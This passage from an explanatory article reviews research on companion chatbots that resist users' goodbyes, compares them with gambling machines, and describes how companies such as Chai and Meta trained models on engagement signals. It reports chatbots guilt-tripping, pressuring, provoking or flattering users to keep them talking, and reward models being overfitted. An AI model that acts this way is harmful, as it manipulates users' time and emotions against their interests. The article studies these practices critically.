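In a third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on a fictional companion app. The user said "I'm going to head off now", and the chatbot gave either one of the five manipulative answers or "Okay. That's all for now". Participants then rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app and to criticise it or warn others, and whether its maker deserved to be sued.

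| Chatbot's answer | Would quit | Would criticise or warn others | Deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay. That's all for now" | 46 | 35 | 17 |
| Fear of missing out | 43 | 36 | 17 |
| Leaving too soon | 48 | 39 | 16 |
| Pressing for a reply | 60 | 52 | 20 |
| Claiming to be hurt | 70 | 62 | 31 |
| Restraint | 74 | 67 | 37 |

The needy and controlling answers did serious damage, but the researchers detected none from the teaser. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas attributes this to people being "not very good at detecting" manipulation of this kind. In his own data, though, participants rated all five answers, including the teaser, as more manipulative than the plain one. They seem to have noticed something about the teaser without holding it against the app.

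A company that watched only for complaints would therefore have an incentive to stop its characters grabbing people by the arm but keep the line that worked best. Noticing the manipulation may offer users some protection, however. In an April 2026 summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the researchers added that people who sense an intention to manipulate them are less likely to carry on out of curiosity.

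These ratings record what people said they intended to do after reading a single exchange on an app they didn't use. A user who hears "one more thing" every night might tire of it, or learn that it's never worth hearing. One participant in the first experiment, unprompted, posted a screenshot of Jessie's answer on Reddit, where others called it "clingy" and "whiny", and one said it reminded them of former friends.

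### The app that let people go

Flourish gave no manipulative answers to 200 goodbyes, which is good evidence that a chatbot can hold a friendly conversation and then let the user leave. If it answered manipulatively more than about 1.5% of the time, finding no cases in 200 would be unlikely.

The researchers attribute the difference to Flourish's focus on wellbeing, which is plausible. But they studied only one such app, so they can't rule out other explanations, such as a different underlying model or different instructions. PolyBuzz's rate was also more than four times Chai's, though both are commercial companion apps, so a motive to keep people talking can't be the whole explanation.

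The audit also does not show that anyone planned the manipulative answers. Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap* treats their presence in the apps' default behaviour as a sign that the creators are trying to prolong conversations, but the researchers leave open whether the answers come from training or from developers' instructions, and whether the designers know how common they are.

### Simulated users and real relationships

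Only the apps' side was real in the audit's 1,200 "real farewells", as the researchers call them. A GPT model played the user, with instructions to ask follow-up questions and encourage detailed replies, and then left abruptly after four messages. "You're leaving already?" is a fairly natural response to that, but it would be odder after a long conversation that had been winding down. The audit may therefore overstate how often real users encounter this tactic, the most common one it found.

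On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked at random from the popular characters shown on the screen. If some of those characters were designed to be jealous or domineering, part of the difference between apps may also reflect which characters were popular that day.

Real relationships with companions last far longer than four messages, and some end worse than anything in the audit. One woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had a relationship with a character that another user had based on a figure from a novel. When she tried to end it because he had become possessive, he threatened suicide. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat frightened her enough that she is reluctant to try another companion. Another woman decided to delete Replika once her exam was over, and said its farewell "made me second-guess everything". When she logged back in several years later for the study,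 it told her it had missed her. The study had 16 participants, too few to show how common such endings are.

The experiments didn't follow anyone beyond a single conversation, so they can't show whether manipulative goodbyes bring people back the next day or drive them away. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This gives some reason to doubt that companions are inherently addictive, but the trial compared two whole activities, so it provides little evidence about the effect of any particular goodbye.

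### Goodbyes to ChatGPT and other general assistants

As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of the audit or the experiments. De Freitas and his colleagues deliberately left out general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and no one appears to have published a similar count for those either.

The closest studies cover related behaviour. Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, listed 37 dark patterns after looking at general assistants and companions, according to 404 Media's *New study reveals the manipulative dark patterns of AI chatbots*. The list helps people recognise a tactic but doesn't show how often chatbots use it. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) gave four general models 368 prompts about emotional attachment to AI. All four encouraged companionship much more often than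 they set boundaries, but encouraging companionship is different from resisting a goodbye.

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that, for policy, it isn't meaningful to separate companion apps from general chatbots that people use for companionship. One man in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had ChatGPT as his partner. When he mentioned that he was tired of studying, it said it wondered whether he would "stop talking to me altogether" once his life improved, although he hadn't said goodbye. Still, it would be a mistake to apply PolyBuzz's 59% to someone who asks ChatGPT for an oven temperature, thanks it and leaves.

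In the autumn of 2026, many people joined a "fake goodbye" trend on TikTok, in which they jokingly told ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app and posted its reply. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) describes replies that drew on dates, events and small habits from the user's past chats. One reply mentioned "roughly 900 instances of the word CHAT" in the user's history. One repost of a video from the trend passed 14 million views.

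The influencer Alexandra Cross captioned her video "How could I ever delete this app????" According to IBTimes UK's *Alexandra Cross' 'Goodbye to ChatGPT' Goes Viral* (2026), some viewers thought the break-up was real and worried that she was isolated, before she explained that she was joking.

A list of shared memories could make someone reluctant to leave, much like Character.AI's deletion notice. It could also be a pleasant way to end, since a chatbot can look back over a friendship without asking the user to stay. The trend doesn't show how often ChatGPT answers an ordinary goodbye this way, because these users had announced something more dramatic than the end of a chat and were hoping for an emotional reply. Anyone who got a plain "Take care!" also had little reason to post it.

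## Where the comparison with gambling machines holds and where it fails

Schüll has extended her work on gambling machines to phone apps, though not to chatbots in particular. In a 2026 radio report published by KQED, she said that gambling "offers a case study of what Big Tech does". She lists four features that social media, video and games share with slot machines: solitude, bottomlessness, speed and teasing.

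Solitude fits chatbots well, since people mostly use them alone. Bottomlessness fits less closely, because a chatbot usually waits for the user to write, whereas a video app plays the next clip unless the viewer stops it. A finished answer is also a stopping cue, unless the chatbot adds a line that hides it. Still, a chatbot will keep answering after a thousand messages, and Shen and colleagues argue that endless topics and parallel chats remove natural stopping cues. Speed fits only the chatbot's half of the exchange, because the user still has to read the reply and think of something to say.

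Jonathan Morrow, a neuroscientist and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, says that apps tease users by working out what they want, withholding it, and showing them something close, then something closer. He gives no example of an app that does this, and software that guessed badly would look much the same. The sponge-cake teaser does fit his description, but the heavy chatbot users whom Shen and colleagues studied describe almost the reverse. They say they get exactly what they want with very little effort, which the researchers call the "AI Genie" phenomenon.

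Schüll sometimes has her students use the four features to rate how harmful an app is. The list is a good prompt for discussion, but a long detective novel would also score highly on solitude and teasing, and the ratings can't show whether a feature makes anyone stay longer.

### Four techniques compared

A chatbot habit can resemble a gambling technique in how it looks, in how it works on people, or in what experiments have measured.

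| Chatbot habit and gambling technique | Appearance | Mechanism | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaser and near miss | Similar: something good seems just out of reach | Different: the user can get an answer by asking | A teaser prolonged chats in an experiment; results for near misses are mixed |
| Praise and loss disguised as a win | Similar: celebration without much to celebrate | Partly similar: both can make people think they are doing better than they are | Mixed for disguised losses; untested for praise |
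| Trailing offer and repeat-bet button | Somewhat similar | Plausibly similar: both make it easy to continue | Little direct evidence for either |
| Uneven answers and unpredictable payouts | Somewhat similar | Possibly similar, but users can improve their odds | Strong in animals; untested for chatbots |

The teaser is a poor match for the near miss, though critics often pair them. A near miss does not make a win more likely, whereas a user who accepts a teaser will almost certainly get an answer, even if it is a dull one. There is also better evidence that teasers prolong conversations than that near misses prolong gambling, because "one more thing" kept people chatting in the farewell experiments. The comparison therefore does not strengthen the case that teasers work.

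Praise and disguised losses have more in common, since both reward someone for a result that may not deserve it. But praise is harder to check. A player who hears a cheerful chime can see that the credit balance has fallen, while the chutney maker has no similar number she can use to check whether her business idea has improved.

A chatbot's trailing offer resembles a gambling machine mainly in how little effort it takes to continue. The gambler presses a button, and the chatbot user types "yes". But the gambler is repeating the same bet, while a tenant who accepts the chatbot's offer to write a firmer letter gets something new.

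The comparison with unpredictable payouts is the least tested. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and Shen and colleagues cite earlier work that listed this among the features that might encourage addictive use. One Reddit user in their study blamed the "variety of new responses" for a ruined attention span. Asking for a fourth version of a story in the hope that it will be brilliant is like taking another spin on a slot machine. But unlike a gambler, who cannot make the machine pay more often, a chatbot user can often get a better answer by explaining what was wrong with the last one.

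### No stake, slower play and something to keep

At six seconds a spin, a gambler makes 600 bets an hour. A chatbot user who spends 40 seconds reading each reply and 20 seconds writing the next message takes only 60 turns an hour, and so has far more time in each turn to wonder whether to carry on. Teasers and suggested replies shorten that time because the user no longer has to think of a question.

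The user also doesn't bet money on the next reply. A gambler who is $80 down may keep playing to win it back, but a chatbot user has no such loss to recover. However, a gambler must eventually stop when the money runs out, while a chatbot user who pays a flat fee can keep talking well past bedtime.

Gamblers lose more money on average the longer they play, but a longer conversation with a chatbot can leave the user with a working program, a better letter or a clearer idea of what to ask a doctor. Time spent is therefore a poor warning sign with chatbots, although it is a reasonable one in a casino.

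### Who profits from an extra turn

A casino expects to make money on every bet, but a chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every reply. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 1,000 messages, and each reply costs the company half a cent. The company keeps $15, or $14 if trailing offers lead the subscriber to send 200 more messages.

Subscription renewal can easily reverse that incentive. In this invented example, if 90% of subscribers renew each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months and the company keeps $150 in total. The extra messages add a fifth to the computing bill, so the company needs an average stay of about 10.7 months to keep the same amount. That requires raising the renewal rate by less than one percentage point, to about 90.7%. If the extra messages annoy people into cancelling, the company loses subscription revenue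 and also pays for more computing.

Advertising makes a chatbot's business more like a casino's. If each reply costs the company half a cent and every tenth reply carries an advertisement that earns ten cents, the company makes an average profit of half a cent per reply, so it earns more from longer conversations. The real figures would depend on the topic. An advertiser may pay well to reach someone choosing an oven, but very little to reach someone who has just typed "yes" to hear about a baking mistake.

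Usage limits, which cap how many messages someone can send in a given period, protect the company from the expense of its heaviest users. They also mean that padding can use up messages the user needs. Someone with ten messages left who uses three on a teaser has only seven for a job application. Those lost messages are the closest thing to a gambler's stake in a flat-fee chatbot. The company may also have a reason to welcome wasted turns, since a user who runs out may pay for a higher limit.

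Extra turns can also supply training data, but a one-word "yes" adds almost no text. It is mainly useful as a signal that the user continued the conversation, and only if developers train on that signal.

According to a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025), companies profit from engagement through advertising, selling data and licensing their products, and OpenAI had reached a valuation of $500 billion. That valuation reflects what investors expect of the whole company and doesn't show that an extra turn of conversation makes money. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) see no apparent economic incentive for companies to encourage people to use chatbots less. This is too sweeping, because a flat-fee service saves money by cutting worthless turns. But it is probably right about devoted subscribers, who might cancel if they learned to do without the product.

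### What studies of compulsive use have found

The study by Shen and colleagues, which they presented at a major conference on human-computer interaction in April 2026, gives the most detailed picture of people who feel unable to stop. The researchers searched 14 Reddit forums and analysed 334 posts and comments from people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. They identified three types:

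- Escapist roleplay, in which people become absorbed in fictional worlds and characters (125 entries).
- Pseudosocial companionship, in which people become attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner (86 entries).
- The epistemic rabbit hole, in which people compulsively ask one question after another (13 entries).

Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described constant preoccupation and 32% a conflict with work, study or other parts of life. Failed attempts to cut down appeared in 23%, and distress when not using the chatbot in 19%. In these entries, people tended to use chatbots for a wider range of things rather than show tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more time to get the same effect.

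These accounts are good evidence that some people struggle badly, but they can't show how common this is, because the researchers looked only for people who said they had the problem. They are also weak evidence about closing lines, because only 13 entries concerned endless questions, the sort of use in which someone might meet the sponge-cake teaser. Roleplayers rated substitutes such as writing stories, drawing or taking up hobbies in 19 entries and called them helpful in 18, which suggests that much of the attraction was the fiction. UBC's announcement of the study, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), adds in its headline that "it might be by design". That may be true, but the study didn't test it, because it did not vary the design of any chatbot.

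*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of ChatGPT use. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

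However, the researchers did not randomise how long people used ChatGPT, so loneliness may have led to longer use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and most people did little more than the researchers asked, averaging 5.3 minutes a day. The randomised comparison was less alarming. People assigned the engaging voice spent the most time, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, yet for a given amount of time they reported less dependence than text users. A feature that lengthens use therefore doesn't necessarily make people dependent.

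*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, with results closer to a pattern familiar from gambling. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. The warm versions were 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Over the same period, sadness at the end of conversations rose, and faster with the warm versions.

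This combination of liking something less and wanting it more recalls the gamblers who kept playing although winning annoyed them. The researchers found it in 23% of participants. That figure describes trends in people's ratings, not a loss of control, so it isn't a rate of addiction. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose their daily chats. The researchers also estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show the pattern. Since that is a difference of only about four percentage points, most people who showed it would probably have done so with a cold chatbot too.

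Kirk and colleagues point out another difference from drugs. A larger dose of a drug typically deepens dependence, but their chatbot produced the most attachment when it was moderately warm, and the warmest version put people off. They suggest that chatbots may do harm mainly by taking time from healthier activities.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found word games more habit-forming than the companion app Replika. Four weeks after the trial, only 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group (22%) said they had continued, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group (62%). But the researchers assigned people to use the companion, and people who seek one out may respond very differently.

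Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed people for longer, surveying 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment in which some had used chatbots daily for emotional and social conversations. They found no detectable difference in problematic use between the two groups, but groups of 69 and 45 people are too small to rule out a modest one. Only seven people (6.1%) scored above the midpoint of the problematic-use scale. The true figure could be higher, because the people who had dropped out were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have a mental-health condition.

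People's reasons for using AI predicted their later problems. Using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, while frequency of use accounted for 22% in a separate calculation. This supports the view that hours of use are a poor measure of problematic use. But the researchers measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. The original version of their scale also counts turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety as a sign of problematic use, so some link with emotional use is almost guaranteed.

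### The dispute over the word "addiction"

In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) object to calling heavy chatbot use an addiction. They argue that the term requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and difficulty functioning, which existing research doesn't provide. They also warn that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation. Heavy use may also be sensible, as when a programmer consults a chatbot all day.

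Their objection has some force, because researchers have modelled several of the questionnaires on criteria for drug addiction. These criteria can be awkward to adapt to chatbots. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh and colleagues left two items out of their main scale, on distress when unable to use the chatbot and on failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey covered similar topics. They added an item about becoming "fully absorbed", which could equally describe someone enjoying their work. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) also reports that existing measures, particularly those based on time, don't match young adults' own accounts of dependence.

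Self-diagnosis is unreliable too. The newspaper To Vima describes a study of 824 adults in which most readily called their Instagram use addictive after researchers nudged them towards the idea. People who post in a forum about addiction have already been nudged in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that distress at losing a chatbot can be grief or an expected response to losing a source of support, rather than a sign of addiction.

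Shen and colleagues reply that the accounts they collected from Reddit do describe the harms the critics found missing, including neglected schoolwork and repeated failures to quit. They accept that researchers can overdiagnose everyday behaviour, but say that ignoring real problems also hurts people. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) also favour treating chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, particularly because it might worsen psychosis in vulnerable people.

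Both sides have a point, partly because they are talking about different people. "Addiction" reasonably describes someone who keeps deleting an app, reinstalling it and missing work, but not everyone who uses a chatbot a lot. The main diagnostic manuals recognise gambling disorder but not chatbot addiction, and nobody has good figures on how many people are affected. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but a person can be attached to a chatbot without being addicted to it, and vice versa.

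### What would make the comparison causal

Most existing studies can't show cause and effect. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found mostly one-off surveys, more than half of them of students.

A company could get better evidence by running an A/B test of the same chatbot with and without teasers and counting excess turns over several months. The farewell experiments were similar but tested only one line in one conversation. A longer trial could show whether people learn to ignore teasers, much as participants in the four-week trial grew less keen on the warm chatbot.

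Even a lasting effect wouldn't show that a chatbot works like a slot machine, since curiosity could explain it just as well. To test the comparison with unpredictable payouts, researchers would have to vary how predictable the quality of the answers is without changing the average quality. They could give one group consistently middling answers and another a mixture of excellent and poor ones. If unpredictability keeps people asking, the second group should send more messages, and should persist for longer once both groups receive only poor answers.

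A claim about addiction would need evidence of lost control as well as longer use. Researchers could ask people each Monday how much they intended to use the chatbot, then see whether those who got teasers exceeded their plans by more than those who didn't, regretted it and still failed to cut down. Repeatedly spending an hour a day after planning to spend ten minutes, and losing sleep as a result, would be far better evidence of addiction than sending a lot of messages.

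## Models trained to keep users talking

A developer who wants longer conversations can train for them directly, with data that every chatbot company already has. The method has three steps:

1. Log each reply and label it 1 if the user wrote again afterwards, or 0 if not. This label is the continuation signal.
2. Train a classifier (a model that predicts labels) on these examples. Given a new reply and the conversation before it, the classifier estimates the probability that the user will write again.
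3. Have the chatbot write several replies to each message and send the one with the highest score, or train the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

The classifier takes the place of an ordinary reward model, but nobody has to be paid to compare replies.

The label doesn't record why someone stopped. Suppose 100 people ask for an oven temperature and get a complete answer. If 80 leave satisfied and 20 write again, the answer scores 0.20. If the reply ends with the sponge-cake teaser and 45 people write again, it scores 0.45, so training favours the teaser. A confusing answer that drove away 80 annoyed people would score 0.20, the same as the complete one. An answer that misread the question, so that 60 people had to repeat it, would get the highest score of the four, 0.60.

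The signal makes more sense in an app that people open for company, where leaving may well mean they got bored. But people also leave because they need to sleep. If a user says good night, a companion's reply of "Sleep well" will nearly always be the last message and get a 0, while "Wait, before you go" will sometimes get an answer. A developer could therefore end up with clingy goodbyes without intending them.

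### Chai's experiments

Chai, one of the companion apps in the farewell audit, was an early public example of this kind of training. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained classifiers on its users' behaviour and tested them in the live app.

Chai Research found it hard to define an engaging reply, so it looked for signs of a bad one. Its blog post about the work lists several, including the end of a conversation and a "retry", when the user asks for a different reply to the same message. The app was sending over 70 million replies a day, at roughly 11 per conversation, and produced about 6 million end-of-conversation signals, one for each conversation. Every conversation therefore supplied at least one "bad" reply, even if the user had stopped for a reason unrelated to the chatbot.

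The chatbot was GPT-J, a small model by current standards, which the researchers had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary conversation data made it bland. It wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one the classifier scored highest. The chatbot's training stayed the same throughout, so the experiments measured the effect of choosing among replies it could already write.

A classifier trained on 12 million examples to predict whether users would continue lengthened conversations by 51%, compared with the same chatbot without a classifier. One trained on as many examples to predict retries lengthened them by 21%. Predicting which replies would get the top star rating from users lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, so the replies people rate most highly are evidently not always the ones that keep them talking.

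Conversations also became 3% shorter when the researchers added a one-second delay to each reply, and 6% shorter with a two-second delay. This is more direct evidence that speed prolongs use than most of the slot-machine experiments provide, although the wait may simply have irritated users.

In the most informative experiment, researchers gave separate groups of new users a chatbot with one of three classifiers, or none, and recorded how many were still using the app on day 30.

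| What the classifier predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retries | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 100 of every 1,000 new users would normally remain on day 30, an increase of 30.3% would raise that number to about 130.

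The classifier that predicted whether the user would continue produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention over the version with no classifier. The one that predicted that the user wouldn't retry barely lengthened conversations but raised retention by twice as much. A habit that lengthens conversations can therefore do little to bring users back, and vice versa.

It isn't clear why. Fewer retries can't explain why the second group kept more users than the first, because retries fell by about the same amount in all three groups. Avoiding retries might still mean avoiding bad replies, since a retry is a fairly plain complaint about a reply. The advantage of predicting both events over predicting retries alone is also uncertain, because each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points. Parts of the paper are unfinished, and one improvement is still given as "X%".

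Chai Research calls day-30 retention its main goal but uses conversation length as an approximation, because a retention test takes a month and may expose users to a bad model. The 30-day experiment is a good reason to distrust that approximation. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper from the company, adds that retention "may not perfectly align" with what matters. Its alternative is the average time spent per visiting user, which is very close to the casino measure "time on device."

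According to its timeline, Chai Research deployed a classifier in March 2023 that was trained on user signals to choose among four replies. The company's undated *Applied Research* page still lists the same general technique, with engagement and monetization as the measures the company hopes to raise. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five commercial companion apps in the audit. This doesn't fit the simple view that training a chatbot to prolong conversations makes it clingy, though the audit came about two years after the deployment and Chai may have changed its training by then.

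### Questions, provocations and premature goodbyes

Irvine and colleagues reported how long people talked but didn't describe the selected replies. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) examined the replies in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an older Meta chatbot, to train classifiers on several signals, including whether the user replied. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies to each message, and a classifier picked one.

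With the "replied" signal, the share of replies that asked the user for information rose from 32.5% to 47.5%. Most of that rise probably came from something other than training to keep users talking, because the share was 43% when the researchers ignored user data and picked whichever of the 20 replies the chatbot assigned the highest probability.

Controversial replies made up 24.5% of those chosen using the "replied" signal, compared with 17% for the ordinary chatbot and 16% when the researchers picked the most probable reply. Unfriendly replies rose too, from 9% to 12.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking people into answering once more, since an angry reply counts as a success under this label. The percentages seem to be based on only about 200 replies per version, so the smaller increase, in unfriendly replies, could be chance. Crowdworkers liked the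 replies chosen to keep the conversation going no better than the ordinary ones.

A classifier that selected for joyful answers of at least five words had the opposite effect, halving the share of controversial replies to 8.5%. People also preferred the replies it selected to the ordinary ones. Both classifiers were trained on the same logs, so the difference came from what the researchers counted as success.

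Another Meta team found that training on users' reactions can even teach a chatbot to end conversations too soon. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to earn "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can attach to a reply. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI, the company's assistant, in the second week. In a live test, the version trained most strongly to earn hearts received 28% more of them, but hearts were rare, so the increase was from 100 to about 128 per 100,000 replies.

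It also used "bye" in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.7%. Users often give a heart as they leave, so training for hearts rewarded farewells, including misplaced ones. In one example, a user greets the chatbot partway through a conversation, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. The versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of replies, which shows that trailing questions aren't an inevitable result of training on users' behaviour, even when the developer hopes to improve retention.

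A classifier can also reward messages that appear in long conversations without prolonging them. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, conversations with romance tended to be longer. A classifier trained on those logs would probably learn to score romance highly, even if it hadn't caused anyone to keep talking.

### Meta's fifteen versions

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, March 2026) is the most detailed account of training for engagement. It describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement. Meta tested the first seven versions mostly in-house, launched the product widely on 29 July 2024, and released eight more versions by the following spring.

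The continuation signal supplemented the main reward, which came from a preference model. That model learned from trained annotators who compared two replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta also trained classifiers to predict whether users would continue the conversation within 10 minutes, give a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write feedback. Of these five classifiers, it kept the ones for continuing, called p(continue), and for thumbs-up.

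Nie and colleagues say these two performed most consistently. In a small study, their scores rose from version 7 to version 12 and largely agreed with the preference model's scores on which versions were better. This makes them convenient, but the agreement isn't independent evidence that they measure something good for users, because the annotators were also choosing the more engaging reply.

Meta used the two classifiers only to help choose training examples. For a message from a real conversation, a model wrote several replies, a scoring system picked the best, and that reply went into the training data if its score was high enough. The next version learned to imitate it. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which training repeatedly adjusts the model so that its replies score higher, used the preference model instead. The continuation signal could still shape the chatbot through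 the examples it helped select, but the chatbot had less opportunity to find odd ways to raise the classifier's score.

The researchers had found several reasons for this caution:

- People often withheld a thumbs-up from an early clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the classifier favoured long answers over questions.
- People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so the classifier learned to like flattery.
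- Positive signals were more common in some kinds of conversation than others. A classifier could do well by recognising, say, a romantic role-play without judging the reply at all.
- The classifiers gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had already seemed before the latest reply.

The first two concern thumbs-ups. None is the problem with the oven answer, which is that a satisfied user's departure counts as a failure. Using both signals may have reduced that problem somewhat, because a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation rewards a reply that the continuation signal would penalize. Meta didn't report testing this.

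### Did people use the characters more?

Meta tested each new version in a seven-day A/B test and reported two measures, breadth and depth. Breadth is roughly the share of days on which people used the characters. Depth is how much people who used the characters at least once used them over the week, apparently counted in messages sent. The table also gives two win rates, one from conversations with the public and one from conversations with staff and contractors. A win rate is how often a reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old version's.

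| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

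On these figures, seven of the eight versions improved breadth and seven improved depth, but only six improved both. *CharacterFlywheel* says in its introduction that seven did. Several of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the gains for versions 11, 13 and 14 are well outside the margins of error. Because Meta also assigned users at random, the new versions almost certainly caused people to use the characters more.

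That doesn't mean p(continue) caused the gain, or that the characters had become harder to leave. Meta changed many things between versions and never reported a test with and without the continuation signal. Some of the gain came from pictures. Adding image generation on request raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9, essentially that version's entire gain. In version 10, the characters began sending pictures unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of engagement.

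The tests were also short. Given Chai's experience, a 19.4% rise in messages over seven days is a poor guide to how many people will still be using the chatbot after a month.

The A/B tests could also select for habits that prolong conversations. If a company repeatedly keeps whichever version people use more, a version that happens to write more teasers has an advantage, even if nobody trained it on a continuation signal. This pressure is much weaker than a classifier's, because each test produces one result for a whole model, while a classifier scores every reply. General assistants could face it too, since OpenAI looks at usage patterns in its A/B tests.

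### The failure of version 12

The reward model trained on public conversations scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time. But people used version 12 no more often than the previous version, and those who used it sent slightly fewer messages.

Nie and colleagues blame overfitting. A reward model is reliable only for replies fairly similar to the ones it learned from. If training pushes the chatbot too far toward higher scores, the chatbot starts writing replies that the reward model overrates. The internal win rate fell to 43.7% while the public one rose sharply, which was a warning sign.

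The team's new rule was to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The team says that versions 13 to 15 followed this rule and that engagement recovered. But version 14 had a public win rate of 68.1% and the largest gain in breadth of any version, and version 11 also did well at 66.5%. A gap between the public and internal win rates seems a better warning sign than the 65% limit, because only the failed version combined a high public rate with an internal rate below 50%. Still, any rule is partly guesswork when it is based on only one clear failure.

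The episode is only mildly reassuring about chatbot habits that prolong conversations. It shows that optimising a score too hard can fail to keep people talking, which gives the company a commercial reason to stop. If a teaser reliably kept people talking, the company would have no such reason to drop it.

### The side effects Meta counted

Training for engagement changed the characters' style, and Meta monitored some of the changes. Stock phrases became more common. "OMG" appeared in about 4% of replies, and "LOL" and "mind blown" each appeared in about 3%. Meta's team wrote software to remove such phrases from the training data and cut their frequency in live conversations by 60%.

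Emoji use was harder to reduce. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a sharp rise in versions 11 and 12, which the team corrected by changing the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data. The figures in its appendix don't show this rise. Emojis appear in 15.9% and 16.7% of those versions' replies, compared with 22.7% for version 8, so the two accounts may come from different sets of test messages.

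In a separate experiment, the researchers deleted every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so it couldn't reward emojis directly. Over 120 rounds of training, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model being trained was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. This supports the idea that praise in earlier messages can lead to more praise in the same way. However, the reward model could still have favoured an excitable tone, which would have encouraged emojis indirectly.

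The characters also became more cheerful. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions. Nie and colleagues present this as an improvement because preachy replies became less common at the same time. Meta's main list of measures doesn't include sycophancy, so the figures don't show whether the characters also flattered people more.

The continuation signal probably wasn't the main cause of the rise in positive sentiment. Positive sentiment had already risen from 47.3% in version 1 to 55.6% in version 7, before the public launch, when Meta had few ordinary users to learn from. The annotators' preferences more likely explain that part of the rise.

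Trailing questions aren't on the list either. It covers the length of replies, lists, emojis, positive sentiment, preachiness, stock phrasing, walls of text, needless refusals, willingness to cooperate and failures to follow instructions. The team listed only the measures it considered most significant, so it may have counted trailing questions without saying so. Counting them would have been easy, since the team already had software that checked replies for particular phrases. The fullest public account of training a chatbot for engagement therefore doesn't show whether the chatbot learned to end its replies with a question.

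### Meta's case for engagement

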